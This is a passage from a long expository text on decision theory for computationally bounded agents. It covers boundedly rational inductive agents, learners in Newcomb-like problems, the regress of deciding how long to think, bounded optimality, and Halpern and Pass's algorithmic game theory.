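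In May 2017, *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* asked whether overcoming the first obstacle would also overcome the second. Suppose the agent trusts a formal system's proofs about what would have happened if it had acted differently. If the system proves that another strategy would have earned a particular payoff, the agent trusts that result at least as much as its own intuition. It could then compare strategies without pretending to have forgotten anything. The post calls this only a "somewhat plausible substitute" for updatelessness. The approach also requires trustworthy answers about actions the agent didn't take, which the first obstacle prevents it from getting.

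More recent proposals, such as Macé and colleagues' open-minded agents, relax the requirement instead. An overview of this approach, updated in May 2026, still describes it as an effort to combine the benefits of updatelessness and learning.

To apply this approach to computations, an agent would have to decide what probability it should have given to a statement before calculating the answer. For a remote digit of pi, a natural choice is the probability that an inductor gives to similar digits it has not computed. The choice is much less clear for a statement that belongs to no obvious family, such as Fermat's last theorem before the agent knew of a proof.

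## Agents that learn from rewards instead of proving what would happen

Proof-searching agents and logical inductors both try to work out what an act would lead to before choosing it, and both can be wrong about acts they never take. An agent could instead rely on the rewards it has received. Oesterheld and colleagues turn this idea into a standard of rationality for agents with limited computing power. Their agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems. In each one, it chooses from a finite list of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given.

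### Promises and tests

Each time the agent makes a choice, it also estimates the reward it will get. It has a collection of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each problem and promise a reward for taking it. The collection might contain every program that runs within some time limit. The agent can test a hypothesis only by taking the option it recommends. A hypothesis's record is the total reward the agent received in its tests minus the total reward the hypothesis promised in them.

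A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) meets two conditions:

- *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it infinitely often, and the hypothesis's record falls below every limit.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and an agent that always estimates 1 never has to test a hypothesis, because none can promise more than 1. Meeting both is harder, because if the rewards a hypothesis promises always arrive, its record never falls, and the agent's estimate can be lower than the promised reward only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimates are at least as high as the promises, and its average reward has to match its estimates.

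Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and the value of a new, remote binary digit of pi. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises that amount. Others recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 1/2. If nobody with the agent's resources can predict the digits, following any of these hypotheses yields at least the promised reward on average. The agent must therefore earn, on average, at least the sure payment or 1/2, whichever is larger. This requires nearly always choosing the digit when the sure payment is below 1/2 and the payment when it is above 1/2.

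A simpler agent might follow whichever rule has had the best results, but this can mislead it if it tries the rules on different kinds of problems. Suppose half the problems offer a choice of 0.2 or 0.4, and the other half offer 0.6 or 0.9. The rule "take the larger number" averages 0.4 if the agent tries it only on the low-reward problems. The rule "take the smallest number above 1/2, if there is one" averages 0.6 if the agent tries it only on the high-reward problems, so the worse rule looks better. A BRIA corrects for this by comparing its own estimates with what each rule promises. The better rule promises 0.9 on the high-reward problems and has always earned at least what it promised, so a BRIA can't go on estimating 0.6 there.

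### An auction for control of the agent

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and adopts the bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

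A hypothesis that predicts higher rewards than the agent receives loses its wealth and most of its influence. The allowance lets it try again later, in case its losses were bad luck. Each hypothesis's total allowance has to grow without limit, but the average amount handed out per round has to shrink to zero, because this money covers losses from bad recommendations. One suitable schedule gives hypothesis number i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n.

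The agent doesn't overestimate because no bidder's wealth can fall below zero, and wealth comes only from allowances and from rewards that exceed bids. Total bids can therefore exceed total rewards by no more than the total allowance, which under this schedule is about 24 over the first million rounds.

To see how the auction works, suppose an agent with just two hypotheses faces the adversarial offer in every round, choosing between a sure 1/2 and the risky option. Hypothesis 1 recommends the risky option and promises 1. Hypothesis 2 recommends the sure option and promises 1/2. Both start with nothing, and hypothesis 1 wins ties.

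| Round | Bid for the risky option | Bid for the sure option | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 |

Hypothesis 1 next wins in rounds 13, 22 and 36. Each win now costs it more than 1/2 and earns nothing, so it has to save up from a shrinking allowance before it can win again. It wins fewer than 30 times in a million rounds.

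The result doesn't depend on the auction. Any BRIA that covers hypothesis 2 must eventually estimate at least 1/2, because following that hypothesis always yields the reward it promises. The BRIA must then earn at least 1/2 on average. The risky option yields nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent has to take the sure one in a share of rounds that approaches 100 percent. A BRIA avoids the omniscient agent's contradiction because it only has to learn an option's reward when it takes that option, while the omniscient agent had to know the value of both options as it chose.

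### Guaranteed payoffs and the choice of one box

The same argument gives a general payoff guarantee. Suppose that in each round a fast program can identify an option and calculate a payoff the agent is sure to get by taking it. Then, in the long run, a BRIA that covers all fast hypotheses earns at least the average of those payoffs. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises this payoff in each round. Because the option always pays what was promised, the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis.

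In a repeated Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, taking one box always pays $1,000,000. A BRIA must therefore average at least $1,000,000 in the long run, and since taking both boxes pays only $1,000, it must almost always take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for random payoffs with a known average. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, independently in each round, taking one box averages $990,000, and the agent again learns to do so.

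In another version of the repeated Newcomb problem, the predictor assumes that the agent will repeat its last choice. The content of the box is then fixed before the round begins, and a fast program can work it out from the previous choice. Taking both boxes is sure to pay that content plus $1,000, so the guarantee now leads the agent to take both almost always, and it earns about $1,000 a round. One-boxing would have filled the box for the next round, but a BRIA ignores later rounds.

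BRIAs usually make the same choices as EDT, and they share its weakness. In the blackmail case with the possible scandal, what a BRIA learns depends on where the decision problem starts. If the case happened repeatedly, a BRIA that chose after each message would learn to pay, since it would then lose $100 million instead of $150 million. One that had to fix its response each day before knowing whether a message would come would learn to refuse, which costs far less on average.

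Researchers usually judge agents that learn from rewards by their regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what some fixed alternative would have earned. Agents that minimize regret must be able to randomize in a way the environment can't foresee, or the adversarial offer defeats them. Oesterheld and colleagues also object that an agent can have low regret and still earn little. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes option A with probability p. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B always pays p/4 more.

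| Policy | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Always B | 1/4 | 0 |

An agent that always takes A has positive regret relative to B, even though always taking B would have cut its reward to a third. This is because the regret calculation holds the payoffs fixed and changes only the act, much as causal decision theory (CDT) does.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these results describe behavior in the limit, and the theory doesn't specify what odds to accept today when betting on an unproved conjecture. Oesterheld explained in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that a BRIA also keeps making every kind of mistake forever, though less and less often.

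How long the agent takes to learn depends on the allowance. Suppose hypothesis 100 would earn 0.5 a round, but a rival reliably earns and bids 0.4. Under the schedule above, hypothesis 100 needs more than 10^1,700 rounds to save 0.4 and win an auction. If the allowance shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, it needs only four million. But by then the agent has handed out about 6,600 in allowances, compared with about 26 under the original schedule, and bad hypotheses can spend that money too.

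Tests are dangerous in the same way as exploration, because a BRIA will sometimes follow a disastrous recommendation. A forecaster can check someone's predictions without acting on them, as Oesterheld pointed out, but an agent that ignores advice to exercise more never learns whether the advice was good.

An agent can instead plan for the worst case where it has no basis for assigning probabilities, as "infra-Bayesian" agents do. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simple game where the option with the higher reward, out of two, might also carry a small risk of losing 1,000. When nearly all worlds had this trap, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4 percent. A conventional Bayesian agent that began 99 percent sure of being safe had a rate of 65 percent, though one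 with accurate starting beliefs did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall against the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

A BRIA is also short-sighted by definition. It takes a blue box that gives a high reward today even if doing so lowers rewards for the next thousand days. Oesterheld suggested also giving the winner of each auction the discounted rewards of later rounds, but had not analyzed this in detail. A hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan would then have to bid less, because a bad hypothesis might win control at step fifty and ruin the plan.

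A BRIA needs more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If it ran within the same limit, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in each round, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test that hypothesis, which breaks the coverage condition. The proof assumes that the agent keeps meeting problems with at least two options where it estimates less than 1. This is the same idea as the contrarian chooser, but here it limits what an agent can consider. The extra time is small because the auction only has to run its current hypotheses and find the highest bid. It exceeds their time limit by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. A logical inductor takes vastly longer because it has to search for a whole list of balanced prices.

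### Cooperation that the theory allows but does not select

Two BRIAs can also play a game against each other repeatedly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem" for BRIAs, which is game theorists' name for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. For any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with any single act, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern as close to it as one likes.

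In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so the theorem allows it. The theorem also allows a pattern where both cooperate 60 percent of the time and the first player defects while the second cooperates the rest of the time, which gives the first an average of 2.4 and the second 1.2. It even allows play that is very close to constant mutual defection.

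The proof builds cooperating agents by controlling when they test:

1. Each agent estimates 1.5 in every round.
2. In nearly all rounds, both cooperate and neither tests any hypothesis.
3. In a few rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 1.5, while the other defects.

A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 2.5 would have earned 3 in an ordinary round. But the agent tests it only when the other player defects, so it earns 1 and its record worsens. The agents meet both conditions because the criterion doesn't require tests at representative times. This makes cooperation possible, but someone has to coordinate the two agents' tests.

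Exact copies need no such arrangement. If a hypothesis that recommends defecting wins the auction in one copy, it wins in the other too, and both get 1. Hypotheses that recommend cooperating earn 2, so the copies learn to cooperate. Agents that differ slightly may not learn to. In the interview with AXRP, Oesterheld described hypotheses that base the choice to defect on an accidental detail, such as a pixel on a wall, and so defect when the other agent doesn't. His experiments generally ended in defection, but they used fairly simple hypotheses that didn't try to coordinate. He was still unsure whether cooperation can arise without fine-tuning.

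### Learners that put a value on each act

Most practical learning systems of this kind are not BRIAs. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A common type of learner estimates the value of each act, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes explores. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what happens to such learners when rewards depend on both the act taken and the learner's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it takes each act (*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*).

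One example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, and the careful days go better, so the car switches to careful driving permanently. Once other drivers know this, they cut in front of it, which makes its journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The trial measured the effect of careful driving under a mixed policy, so it didn't measure the effect of a policy of always driving carefully.

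The main result uses an idea from philosophical decision theory. A policy is *ratifiable* if every act it ever takes has the highest expected reward, assuming that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that under two conditions, a learner's policy can converge only to a ratifiable one:

- The probability of taking an act whose estimated value is at or near the top approaches 1.
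- If the policy settles down, the estimates for all acts become accurate. This normally requires the learner to explore every act infinitely often.

This is because if the learner settled on a policy under which some other act yielded more reward, exploration would eventually reveal this, and the learner would move away from the policy.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the learner takes only the opaque box with probability p, and otherwise takes both boxes. The opaque box holds 10 with the same probability p, and the other box always holds 5. Taking only the opaque box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. Taking both is better whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both every time, which earns 5. But the average reward of a policy is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to take only the opaque box every time, which earns 10. A learner might settle on this policy,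 but only if it stops exploring and so never gets accurate estimates for the acts it has given up.

A BRIA takes one box when the predictor foresees what it will actually do in each round, including when it is testing an action. But the predictor in this environment knows only the learner's probabilities. When a learner that nearly always takes one box explores by taking both, the opaque box is still almost certainly full, and the learner gets 15. Garrabrant's exploring agent failed against an equally strong predictor for the same reason. If the predictor instead forecasts the act itself with a fixed and high enough accuracy, taking one box earns a higher average reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner learns to do so.

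### Death in Damascus

Bell and colleagues show that some learners never settle on a policy. Their example is a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1976. Death will come for you tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and you survive only if you are in the other city. Death has already picked a city by predicting your policy. Survival is worth 10. If you stay in Damascus with probability p, Death goes there with probability p too, so staying is worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing to Aleppo is worth 10p.

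The two acts are equally good only when p is 1/2, so tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5. Now take a learner that chooses the act with the higher estimate 90 percent of the time and the other act 10 percent of the time:

1. Suppose staying has the higher estimate. The learner stays with probability 0.9, and Death usually goes to Damascus.
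2. Staying now pays 1 on average, and fleeing pays 9.
3. The estimates follow these rewards until fleeing looks better.
4. The learner then flees with probability 0.9, Death usually goes to Aleppo, and the values swap.

The learner's policy jumps between these two states forever and never reaches the fair coin. In either state it earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Cutting exploration to 1 percent lowers the average to about 0.2, because the learner becomes easier to predict.

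A learner whose action probabilities vary smoothly with its reward estimates can do better. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, the best policy is to flee two thirds of the time, and in simulations such learners reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts where these learners almost surely never converge. The only ratifiable policy there is to choose each act with equal probability, and when the learner gets close to that policy, further learning moves it away again.

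More computing power wouldn't fix either failure, because the learners fail even with the most accurate estimates possible. They assign values to individual acts, but the reward depends on the whole policy. Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies instead. In a Newcomb problem with prizes of $10 and $1, it took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, the same threshold that EDT gives for those prizes. But the researchers told the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

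### Can a theory of choice leave out learning?

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, has argued that decision theorists make a basic mistake when they describe an agent's beliefs first and then ask how it should act on them. "Realistic agents have to learn everything they know," Kosoy wrote in a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden 2019). An agent in Newcomb's problem believes that the predictor is reliable, and it must have learned this somehow. If it learned this from repeated encounters, it also learned that taking one box is followed by a million dollars. It can then treat the act as the cause of the money, whatever the physical order of events, and take one box.

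Kosoy applied the same test to other paradoxes. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads can't learn from experience that the predictor would have responded to what it would have done, unless it can make commitments and watch their results. In a repeated blackmail problem like the one with the scandal, Kosoy's learner uses incomplete models, which describe only part of the world, and it acts on the one that guarantees the most:

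- One model says that the chance of a scandal is 0.4 percent whatever the agent does. By refusing to pay, the agent can then keep its average loss to $0.6 million.
- Another says that there is never a scandal if the agent pays. This fits everything the agent observes, but a scandal may come without any message, so the model guarantees only that the loss won't exceed $150 million.

The agent therefore refuses. Unlike a BRIA that chooses after the message has arrived, it compares ways of handling the whole round.

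Demski agreed that theories of choice and learning belong together but doubted that repetition solves every problem. Suppose a predictor learns from past choices. An agent that takes one box gives up $1,000 now to gain $1,000,000 at the next encounter. If it values rewards at that encounter at less than a thousandth of present ones, it takes both boxes. Kosoy accepted this result because such an agent prefers the immediate $1,000.

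Demski then considered the last Newcomb problem an agent will face, where no later rewards give it a reason to take one box. If the agent can foresee that it will take both boxes in the last round, it has less reason to take one in the round before, and the same reasoning can extend back to the first round. A predictor that has studied the agent's program might also be right in the first round. An agent of the kind that takes one box would then earn more from the start, so Demski thought impatience alone did not explain the failure.

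Kosoy replied by asking how the agent knows that the predictor will be right the first time. The agent might have met many other predictors, but then it has again learned that one-boxing earns more. Kosoy also doubted that agents must do well against every weak predictor. A program that always defects could include a comment saying it does so only because it predicts that its opponent will defect, and nobody would want an agent to cooperate with such a program.

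An agent may be able to get the necessary experience by thinking. Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) compares this to a chess player who imagines a line of play, sees that it loses and picks another move. Similarly, an agent that faces a problem for the first time can work through smaller versions of it, including the same game between players with less time to think. Even a single Prisoner's Dilemma then resembles one round of a long series, and agents might cooperate as they do in repeated games. But repeated games have many stable outcomes, good and bad, which is the same difficulty that the folk theorem raises for BRIAs.

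In the comments on Finnveden's post, Demski suggested using this method on the problem where the agent can simulate the predictor. The agent might learn through practice to decide early. Kosoy replied with a version based on ordinary repetition. The agent can learn that if it cooperates and runs no programs that need a lot of computation, the predictor cooperates too. It would then leave its extra computing power unused because doing so had been rewarded.

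Kosoy's demand for an account of where the agent's beliefs come from is fair, and it makes Newcomb's problem somewhat less mysterious. But it doesn't resolve the difficulty of an agent that meets a problem only once. The guarantees for learners cover long sequences of choices and allow any one choice to be wrong, so such an agent has to rely on its experience with other problems. It must then judge which of those are similar enough, and neither Kosoy nor Demski had a general method for that.

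## What it costs to think, and to decide how long to think

A budget limits how much an agent can compute, but computing within that limit doesn't reduce the agent's utility. When Savage described the bet on a remote digit of pi, he asked whether his theory could allow for "the cost of thinking", or whether that would "entail paradox". In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard that allows for this cost. Type I rationality is the ordinary maximization of expected utility, which ignores the cost of thinking. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", as quoted in Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*.

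In the choice between betting on the digit of pi and taking a sure payment of 0.6, for example, an agent that doesn't calculate the digit takes the 0.6. An agent that calculates it finds a 1 half the time and takes the bet, and otherwise takes the 0.6, so it averages 0.8. The calculation is worth 0.2, and a type II agent should carry it out only if it costs less than that.

### Deciding how long to think

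To apply this rule, the agent has to know what the calculation costs, and finding out may take thought as well.

1. Suppose the agent thinks the calculation is equally likely to cost 0.1 or 0.5. The average, 0.3, is more than the 0.2 it would gain, so it shouldn't start.
2. It could first find out which cost is right. Half the time it would learn that the cost is 0.1, do the calculation and gain 0.1. Finding out is therefore worth 0.05 on average.
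3. The agent may not know what finding out costs. If that is equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.15, the average of 0.09 is too high. A further check to settle this question would gain 0.02 half the time, so it is worth 0.01.
4. The further check has a cost too, and the agent may not know that either.

The amounts at stake shrink quickly here, from 0.2 to 0.05 to 0.01. An agent that knew every check uses up at least 0.02 could stop at step 3. But working through these steps is also thinking, and a strict type II agent should have first decided whether it was worth the effort.

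Economists face the same regress when they model people with limited reasoning. They often assume that a person chooses acts imperfectly because finding better ones takes too much effort, but still chooses the best possible method of deciding. It is unclear why someone who can't find the best act should be able to find the best method, which is often harder to find.

### Lipman's answer

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tries to show that this assumption is harmless. In one example, an agent can take $100 or the value of a complicated function, such as one that pays $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can read the function's definition but doesn't know what it pays. Lipman treats this like ordinary uncertainty about the state of the world, although one of the two states is mathematically impossible. Computing then rules out impossible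 states.

Lipman's model starts with the plain acts at level 0. Level 1 adds procedures such as using a calculator before choosing. The agent may not know how long the calculator will take, so level 2 adds ways of finding that out, and so on. Lipman looks for a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options in the set.

The levels 1, 2, 3 and so on generally don't reach a point where no new procedures appear, even if they continue forever. A procedure could make one calculation about the uncertainty at level 0, then one about level 1, and so on without end. This procedure belongs to no finite level, but an agent that has all those levels available could use it. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the finite ones, then more levels after that, and proves that a long enough sequence does reach such a point.

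The proof requires a cap, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about in one computation. Without a cap, by a version of Cantor's diagonal argument, there would always be more procedures than states, so the states could not describe the agent's uncertainty about every procedure.

At the fixed point, the agent takes the option that looks best to it. Lipman argues that no other assumption makes sense, since nobody knowingly takes an option that looks worse. This ends the regress for the economist, because the model includes all the agent's doubts about its methods. The economist can now say that "the agent chooses what seems to be the best method" without assuming abilities the agent lacks.

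Lipman has shown that the regress has a consistent limit, but his result doesn't establish when an agent should stop thinking. The proof doesn't show how to construct the fixed point, and it takes the agent's first impressions of every option as given, however mistaken. The model fits an agent that wisely takes the 0.6 at once, but it fits equally well an agent that spends a week on the digit because the calculation looked easy. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve all the uncertainty about itself.

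### Judging each level separately

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects that such endless hierarchies have little to do with the problems people face, because each extra level takes much more thought and soon adds very little. He proposes judging each level on its own. An act is rational if no other act has a higher expected value, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way has a higher expected value once the time and effort it takes are included. At the twelfth level, the best option is probably not to deliberate at all. No regress starts, because each level can be judged without first judging another.

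The verdict on a way of deciding can differ from the verdict on the resulting choice. Thorstad describes someone who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it may mean rejecting an excellent $100 room six miles away and booking a barely adequate one for nearly $150. Thorstad says the method was rational but the booking was not.

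Herbert Simon, the economist who pioneered the study of bounded rationality, held that behavior is rational in the relevant sense if it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad's counterexample is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would be too much work, so accepting most of them unchecked may be a good policy, but the answer of 10 cents is still wrong.

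Under Thorstad's proposal, an agent does not have to justify its method before using it, but it may still have no idea whether that method is the best one.

### The best program instead of the best act

Russell and Subramanian think type II rationality asks for the wrong thing. A type II chess player must run whichever calculations lead to the best move among all those it could finish in time, and choosing those calculations may take far longer than running them. They propose bounded optimality, which asks for the best program on a given machine. In their notation, the program should be

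argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that the machine M can run,

where V is the average utility of running l on M in the environments E that the agent may face. The definition needs no separate charge for thinking, because the world carries on while the program computes. A chess program that finds perfect moves too slowly loses on time.

Some program always meets this standard on a finite machine, because the machine can hold only finitely many programs and at least one of them scores highest. Eight megabytes of memory, for example, hold 2^26 bits (about 67 million), so there are 2^(2^26) possible contents.

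One of their examples has three decision rules. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds and recommends an act worth 0.2. Rule 2 takes 5 seconds for an act worth 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds for an act worth 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. The agent then takes the best act that a completed rule has recommended, and gets nothing if no rule has finished.

If the agent runs the rules in order, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds:

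- With probability 0.2, the deadline comes before 2 seconds and the agent gets 0.
- With probability 0.5, it comes between 2 and 7 seconds and the agent gets 0.2.
- With probability 0.3, it comes after 7 seconds and the agent gets 0.5.

The average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Rule 3 never finishes in time. The same calculation gives the value of the other programs worth considering:

| Program | Average value |
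|---|---|
| Rule 1 alone | 0.16 |
| Rule 2 alone | 0.25 |
| Rule 3 alone | 0.21 |
| Rule 1, then rule 2 | 0.25 |
| Rule 1, then rule 3 | 0.21 |
| Rule 2, then rule 3 | 0.25 |

Running rule 1 before rule 2 gains 0.06 when the deadline is early but loses 0.06 by delaying rule 2, so the two programs tie. If the deadline were known to be 10 seconds, rule 3 alone would be best and earn 0.7. When the deadline is uncertain, a sequence can beat any single rule. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to finish reading each address before the next letter arrives. At the machine's most productive speed, the best sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single rule.

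### The designer has the same problem

Finding the best program also takes thought. It is easy with three rules, but with n rules there are 2^n sequences to consider, even after proving that the rules can go in order of quality. Russell and Subramanian give a faster method, whose running time grows with n² times the total running time of the rules. They acknowledge that they have not yet found the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer.

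So the agent can always meet the demand of bounded optimality, but the designer may be unable to. The usual reply is that a designer works once while the program decides many times. If finding a better program uses up 1,000 units of value and the program gains 0.01 units more per decision, it makes up for the search after 100,000 decisions. That is a good reason to put the effort into design, but the designer has to guess the gain before searching, so the regress starts again. MacFie, who weighs the quality of mathematical guesses against the computation they take, avoids the regress by assuming an analyst with no limits. He says that this is untrue of real analysts, but that modeling their doubts "creates a regress".

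A designer who settles for less than the best program doesn't need to know when the deadline is likely to come. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs, in turn, the programs that would be best for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. With the three rules above, it runs rule 1 twice and then rule 3. On a machine four times as fast, rule 1 first finishes after half a second and rule 3 after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, the agent on the faster machine has an act ready that is at least as good as the one the best program has ready on the original machine. Faster hardware replaces part of the designer's work, but someone still has to know how good the rules are and how long they take.

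### A bet on a prime number

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) extends game theory to account for computing resources. Each player chooses a program, and payoffs depend on both the programs' moves and the time, memory or random bits the programs use.

Their first game has one player, who sees a random odd number of n binary digits and says whether it is prime. A right answer wins $2 and a wrong one loses $1,000. The player can also decline to answer and receive $1. If computing is free, the player should always test the number, however long it is. Suppose instead that a reliable test costs c dollars, and that a fraction q of such numbers are prime. The options are then:

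| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Test the number and answer | 2 − c |
| Decline to answer | 1 |
| Say "not prime" without testing | 2 − 1,002q |

With 100 digits, q is about 3 percent, so an untested answer loses about $27 on average. The player should test if the test costs less than $1, and otherwise decline. A quicker test that errs once in 10,000 cases lowers the expected winnings by about 10 cents, so it is worth using if it costs less than about 90 cents.

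Halpern and Pass expect most people to decline when the number is long and testing is expensive. With these payoffs, declining is right only up to about 2,900 binary digits. Primes become rarer as numbers get longer, and beyond that length fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, so saying "not prime" without testing is worth more on average than the $1 for declining.

In ordinary theory, a plan that is best on average is also best for each piece of information the player might receive, but this game breaks that rule. The best plan for 100-digit numbers may be to decline every time. But if the number is prime, the best program for that number prints "prime" immediately and wins $2. Like the program that prints the right digit of pi, it has the answer built in, and the player can't tell that it is the one to use without a lot of computation.

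Halpern and Pass assume that players already know, from experience or analysis, which program is best. The effort of working this out doesn't reduce a player's payoff, so Good's regress doesn't arise within the game.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a charge for randomness

In a Nash equilibrium of these games, as in a program equilibrium, neither player gains by being the only one to change programs. In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third.

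Halpern and Pass now charge 1 for a program that always plays the same move and 2 for one that randomizes. No equilibrium is left:

1. Suppose that some pair of programs is an equilibrium and that one of them randomizes. Its average result is a weighted average of the results of the moves it mixes.
2. At least one of those moves, played every time, therefore does as well as the mixture. It also costs 1 less, so the player would gain by switching to it. No program in an equilibrium can randomize.
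3. Both programs must then play fixed moves. If the moves are the same, either player would gain 1 by switching to the move that beats the other.
4. If the moves differ, one player loses. That player would gain 2 by switching to the winning move, at no extra cost.
5. Every possible pair fails, so there is no equilibrium.

The charge for randomizing removes the equilibrium. According to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), Halpern and Pass also showed that their games always have an equilibrium when randomizing is free.

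How much this matters depends on the size of the penalty for randomizing. If randomizing loses a player an extra k points, with k below 1, and both players choose each move with equal probability, neither can gain more than k by switching strategies. A penalty of a thousandth of a point therefore leaves them a thousandth of a point away from equilibrium.

Penalizing time can have the same effect as penalizing randomness. Suppose that 10,000 steps are free and further steps are penalized. A program that always stops within T coin tosses can only produce probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/2^T, so it cannot play rock, paper and scissors with probability exactly one third each. The program can toss twice, assign a move to each of three results and start again after two tails, but then it has no fixed stopping time. If it gives up after 10,000 tails in a row and plays rock, an opponent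 who always plays paper gains an average of 2^−10,000 of a point per game. Strictly, the game has no equilibrium, though the gain is too small for anyone to notice.

Halpern and Pass suggest that such costs help explain why rock-paper-scissors champions don't randomize evenly. They concede that the right choice of costs can turn almost any behavior into an equilibrium, so the strength of such an explanation depends on independent evidence for the costs.

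### When free information does harm

Good had proved in 1967 that an ideal agent never expects to lose by accepting free information before it chooses. Let P(e) be the probability of observing e, and U(a | e) the expected utility of act a after that observation. Then

max over a of Σ P(e) U(a | e) ≤ Σ P(e) max over a of U(a | e).

The agent chooses one act for all observations on the left side, and the best act for each observation on the right. The right side can't be smaller, because the agent could still choose the same act every time. The proof assumes that the agent updates its probabilities correctly and that observing doesn't change anything the agent's success depends on.

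It also assumes that using the information takes no effort. In the example with the deadline, the agent could earn 0.25 by running rule 2 alone. Now say it gets a free, true report that raises the value of rule 2's recommendation from 0.5 to 0.6 but takes a second to read. Rule 2 then finishes after 6 seconds, and the deadline comes later than that with probability 0.4. The agent averages 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so reading the report leaves it slightly worse off.

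An agent that can throw the report away at once still earns 0.25. An agent loses only if it has to read the report or spend time finding out whether to read it. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the standard view that in apparent exceptions to Good's result, learning uses up something the example leaves out, such as time or effort, and that once this is counted the agent faces an ordinary trade-off. That seems right about this example, but it does not cover the agent that lost $999,000 by working out the predictor's forecast. That agent would have lost the money even if the calculation had taken no effort.

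Some theories of deliberation require an agent to use all the available information before it chooses. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) calls this "a tall order" for a limited agent, since real deliberation always has costs. He accepts the requirement in order to compare the best versions of evidential and causal decision theory.

### Paradoxes and hard problems

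The regress is a contradiction only for an agent that must finish justifying each step of thought before taking it. Such an agent could never begin thinking, so it could never act. An agent without that requirement only has to find a good moment to stop. Finding the exact best moment may take more computation than any agent has available, but an agent can do well even if it sometimes stops too early or too late.

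Bounded optimality and the bet on a prime are also optimization problems. The first has a best answer, though it may be impossible to find, and the second is simple once the player knows the costs. Savage's worry about paradox seems unfounded for a single agent choosing among finitely many programs whose values don't depend on which one it is expected to choose.

In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the payoffs contradict the assumption that each player chooses a best reply to the other. The contradiction resembles the one in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, with an opponent in place of the agent's own program. It can also lead to predictable losses, because a player who stops randomizing to save half a point will lose a whole point per game to anyone who foresees the fixed move.

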